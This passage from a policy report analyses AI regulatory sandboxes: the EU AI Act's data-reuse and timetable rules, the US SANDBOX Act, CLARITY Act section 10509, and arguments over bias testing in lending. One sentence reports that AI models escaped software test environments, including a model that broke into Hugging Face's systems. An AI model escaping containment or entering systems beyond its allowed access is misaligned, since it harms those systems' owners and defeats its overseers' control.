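Article 59 goes further by relaxing the GDPR's limits on reusing personal data for new purposes. Inside a sandbox, a developer may reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose if the AI system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health care or public services. The data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The developer must keep them in a separate, protected environment, make no decisions about the people concerned, and delete the data afterwards.

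A welfare agency in NAV's position might use this route to train a model on old case files, but Article 59 does not override laws that allow data to be used only for the purposes they name. A commercial lender would probably not qualify, because credit is not one of the listed areas.

Article 58 leaves the entry criteria and procedures to the European Commission, and the 2026 amendments add rules on governance and the role of data-protection authorities. The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, but they do not change Article 59 or the protection from fines. Under Article 57, the authority must write a report on the results of each project, but it becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree.

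### Which rules apply in December 2026

The amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It changed the timetable as follows:

| Rule | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias | August 2, 2026 | Applies, now under Article 4a |
| Duty to check high-risk systems for bias, in areas such as credit and hiring | August 2, 2026 | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
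| The same duty for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Applies from August 2, 2028 |
| At least one working sandbox in every EU country | August 2, 2026 | Due by August 2, 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. Standards bodies published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Legislators moved the permission out of Article 10, where the delay would have postponed it too, so that providers could lawfully begin looking for bias before they had to. An EU lender may already use data on ethnicity to test its credit model if it meets the conditions, but the Act will not require the model's provider to check for bias until December 2027.

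## How the proposal was received, and the US dispute over AI waivers

The Brookings report was better known for its account of algorithmic bias than for its sandbox recommendation, which drew little direct response. European legislators allowed firms to use sensitive data to counter bias, while US lawmakers took up sandboxes mainly to exempt AI companies from rules.

The lawmakers who later proposed AI sandboxes credited other precedents. Senator Ted Cruz's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, cited more than fifty countries with sandboxes for financial services. It also cited Utah, which opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020 and one for all industries in 2021. In support of a separate finance bill, the House Financial Services Committee cited the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action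 Plan and the work of a House task force on AI.

Alex Engler's *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023), also from Brookings, discussed sandboxes as one of several ways for governments to discover algorithmic harms, along with transparency requirements, audits and complaints. Engler focused on what regulators could learn, whereas the federal bills put regulatory relief for firms first.

### From bias tests to general waivers

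Representatives French Hill and Ritchie Torres and Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act in August 2024, and Hill and Rounds led its reintroduction in July 2025. The bill would let financial firms test AI products without the threat of enforcement and ask for waivers of statutes as well as regulations, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz proposed a program for all industries in September 2025. In July 2026, a version of the finance bill appeared as section 10509 of the Senate's CLARITY Act, which is mostly about cryptocurrency.

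Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton wanted relief so that firms could look for bias, but neither Cruz's bill nor section 10509 requires an applicant to measure it. A lender could apply to run a bias test or to collect less data about its loan applicants.

### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in Congress on September 10, 2025. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run its sandbox program. A company would name the federal rules it wanted waived or modified and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks. The director would send the application to every agency responsible for one of those rules, and each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension.

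A company could appeal a refusal to the director, who could then approve the application. This means the White House could overrule the CFPB if it refused to relax a lending rule. The director could also propose a waiver that no company had requested, and firms could then apply to use it.

A waiver would take effect only once the company had signed an agreement on how to reduce the risks. The company would have to disclose publicly that it was in the program and report any harmful incident within 72 hours. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages or a court order.

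These safeguards do not clearly cover discrimination. Agencies would weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, which would hardly cover a wrongly refused loan. An agency might treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but the bill does not direct it to.

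The program could also lead to permanent changes. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could act on the list through an expedited procedure. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, describes the same feature as an advantage because Congress could make precise adjustments to old regulations. Much depends on what counts as operating safely. A lender that never compared its approval rates by race could report no discrimination, and the director might take that as a reason to recommend repealing the rule.

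The SANDBOX Act had not left committee by June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker. It was still a proposal when the Center for American Progress criticized it in September.

### Section 10509 of the CLARITY Act

The July 22, 2026 text of the *Clarity Act* would require each of six federal financial regulators, including the CFPB and the Federal Reserve, to set up or designate an "AI Innovation Lab". To apply, a firm would submit an "alternative compliance strategy" that names a regulation it wants waived or modified and proposes another way to comply. The firm would have to explain why its alternative is essential to its operations and how it would manage the risks.

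It would also have to explain how the project would help the public, for example by widening access to a financial product, and the business or the market, for example by improving efficiency. The project could not pose a systemic or national security risk and had to be consistent with the purposes of anti-money-laundering rules, but no requirement on the list addressed discrimination.

The agency must approve the project if the firm shows that it more likely than not meets these requirements. It may add conditions and limit the project's size. From approval until the project's end date, the agency may enforce the waived regulation only as the strategy provides.

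| | SANDBOX Act | Section 10509 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules | Regulations and guidance of any federal agency | Regulations of six financial agencies |
| If an agency misses its deadline | The director presumes that it does not object | The project gains approval automatically after 240 days |
| Length | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten | At least one year, with no stated maximum |
| Notice to consumers | Required | Not required |
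| Names of firms in reports to Congress | Required | Forbidden |

Senate Republicans released a revised CLARITY Act on September 10. *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (Crypto in America, 2026) describes changes to the provisions on decentralized finance and credit unions, but not to those on the AI labs. On September 15, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take up the bill, well short of the 60 votes it needed (*Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms*, EconoTimes, 2026). The vote doesn't show how senators viewed section 10509, because the main dispute was over ethics rules for President Trump's crypto interests.

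In mid-November, Daodu (2026) was still asking in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* whether the bill could pass before January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of both measures would have to start again. The House committee had approved its own version of the finance bill in May 2026, but it had not become law either.

### The civil rights groups' objections

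On September 14, the day before the Senate vote, nine civil rights, housing and consumer organizations wrote to Senate leaders that they could not support section 10509 (Common Cause and others, 2026). One of them was the Legal Defense Fund, which had helped appoint Upstart's monitor in 2020. The organizations described several things that, in their view, a firm could legally do under the section.

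One was to stop collecting data on race and ethnicity for mortgages. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes lenders report such data, and a CFPB regulation sets out the details. The bill would let a firm ask for a waiver of that regulation. A nonbank mortgage company could apply to the CFPB alone, while a bank would need approval from both its own regulator and the CFPB. But the firm would have to explain why collecting less data was essential to its operations, and section 10509 covers only regulations, not the disclosure law itself, which also calls for racial data.

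Still, the objection is serious, because the waiver would leave both the lender and its regulator without the group labels needed to test for bias.

The groups also warned that a firm could escape enforcement even if evidence showed that it had unlawfully refused mortgages to Black applicants who were about as creditworthy as white applicants. This is partly right, because an agency that had waived its fair-lending regulation could enforce it only in the way the firm's strategy allowed, and the other financial regulators generally could not enforce it at all. But the refusals would still be illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Section 10509 does not waive either statute or stop rejected applicants, states or the Justice Department from suing.

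The drafting leaves unclear whether the regulators themselves could still act against discrimination. One clause preserves their power to act against fraud, market manipulation, and unsafe or unsound practices, but it doesn't mention discrimination. A firm could argue that Congress left it out on purpose, while an agency could answer that it was enforcing the statute rather than the waived regulation. Congress could settle this by adding civil rights laws to the clause.

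A firm would also be better protected than Upstart was. CFPB staff could revoke Upstart's first letter at any time, whereas section 10509 gives agencies no general power to withdraw an approval. An agency could attach conditions to an approval, set consequences for not following the strategy, or ask a court to stop a project that posed an immediate danger to consumers.

The objection about secrecy is correct. The bill would bar regulators from naming the participating firms in their annual reports to Congress, which would contain only aggregated findings, trends and lessons. Agencies could publish the names elsewhere but would not have to. An outside group like the Student Borrower Protection Center, which studied Upstart, might therefore not know which lenders to examine.

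The groups cite AI models that escaped software test environments, including an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. These cases show that technical containment can fail, but not whether a lender would discriminate under a legal waiver.

Other critics focused on the incentives. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the House bill, as introduced, seemed to let companies exempt themselves from consumer protection law just by using AI. In July 2026, 78 organizations acknowledged in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026) that AI could benefit consumers and reduce costs, but they opposed the labs because firms could deploy AI without the necessary protections.

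Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy coalition, also published the most detailed critique, *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Woodall 2026). Woodall argues that financial firms do not need waivers because they already use AI within existing law, for purposes such as credit scoring and customer service. He goes too far when he writes that regulators could enforce federal statutes only through the firm's strategy, because the July text of section 10509 restricts only the enforcement of the waived regulation. He rightly complains that the legislation requires no ongoing tests or audits for racial bias, when even Upstart's first letter required such tests.

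### The case for the waivers

Supporters argue that regulators will write better rules if they watch the technology in use. Rounds (2025) presented the finance bill as a way for firms and regulators to test AI projects together. Heinrich argued in a release from his office, *Heinrich, Rounds, Tillis, Kim Reintroduce Legislation Supporting AI Innovation in Financial Services*, that guardrails should draw on real use. Turner Lee and her co-authors had made much the same argument in 2019. The argument has some force in lending because lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they reject.

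Rounds also cited the Card Policy Council, which said AI had raised one card network's fraud detection rates by up to 300% and prevented more than $50 billion in fraud over three years. It said another network had blocked over $40 billion in attempted fraud. These are large benefits if the figures are right, but the networks achieved them without the proposed labs, so the figures are better evidence for using AI in finance than for waiving rules.

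The argument that waivers would reduce uncertainty is stronger. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, the chip designer Arm supported Cruz's bill because a transparent waiver process would reduce the uncertainty that slows innovation. Upstart had complained of similar uncertainty in 2020. Under section 10509, a lender could propose a definite standard, such as an approval ratio of at least 0.90 for every group, and offer to report results quarterly and look for a better model whenever it fell short. If the agency agreed, both sides would know the terms before the test began. The American Fintech Council (2025), an industry association, emphasized that the labs would be supervised and presented the bill as a route to inclusive consumer finance. An agency could run the labs this way, but the bill would also let it approve a project with no bias standard.

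Critics charge that waivers leave consumers unprotected, and supporters reply that much of the law would still apply. Lawfare's analysis notes that Cruz's program could not waive federal statutes, rescind state laws or take away consumers' rights to sue. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* likewise notes that state and local rules would stay in effect. Cruz's bill also addresses the complaint about secrecy by requiring annual reports that name and describe every company with a waiver.

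This defense has some merit, but private suits are a weak substitute for supervision in lending because a rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, not the pattern across applicants. Relman Colfax found the gap in Upstart's approval rates by analyzing the whole pool of applicants, which no single borrower could have done.

Rounds said the finance bill aimed to balance innovation and consumer protection, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Steil, Rounds propose bill to unleash AI innovation*. Supporters of section 10509 can point to several provisions that protect consumers. Agencies could refuse weak applications, cap the size of a test and attach conditions, and they would have to take public comment on their rules for the labs. The level of protection would depend on the agency. One that wanted to protect borrowers could require bias tests from every lender, but an understaffed agency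 could miss the deadline, and the project would then be approved automatically.

### What a waiver would add after the changes in disparate-impact enforcement

Meanwhile, the federal government was retreating from disparate-impact liability without using waivers. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability under any law or regulation. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to state in its fair-lending regulation that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not permit disparate-impact claims, and by mid-2026 it had rolled back the regulation.

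The federal government was therefore already unlikely to bring a case over a neutral model against the hypothetical lender with the 20-point gap. Disparate treatment was still illegal, though, and state law might prohibit unjustified disparities. In mortgage lending, private plaintiffs could also sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers disparate impact. An executive order cannot overturn that ruling. Neither bill would block such suits, so a waiver would give this lender little protection against the people most likely to sue it.

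A waiver could make regulatory relief last longer. A new president can reverse an executive order and a new CFPB director can start to rewrite a regulation, but an approval under section 10509 would bind the agency until the project ended. Under Cruz's bill, a company that kept to its agreement could hold a waiver for up to ten years.

A waiver could also help lenders collect data on race. Outside mortgage lending, the CFPB's regulation generally forbids them to ask applicants about their race, with exceptions such as self-tests. A lender could use section 10509 to request a wider exception and measure the gap directly, instead of estimating people's race as Relman Colfax had to. This would come close to the narrow safe harbor in the Brookings report. But the retreat from disparate impact has left lenders with less to fear from what a test might find and less reason to run one.

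Lawmakers can create an AI waiver program that keeps a ban on intentional discrimination in force, as Texas did in 2025. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act created a sandbox in which firms may test AI systems for up to 36 months with some state rules waived. The state may not waive the act's ban on developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The ban is narrow, though, because under the act a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent.
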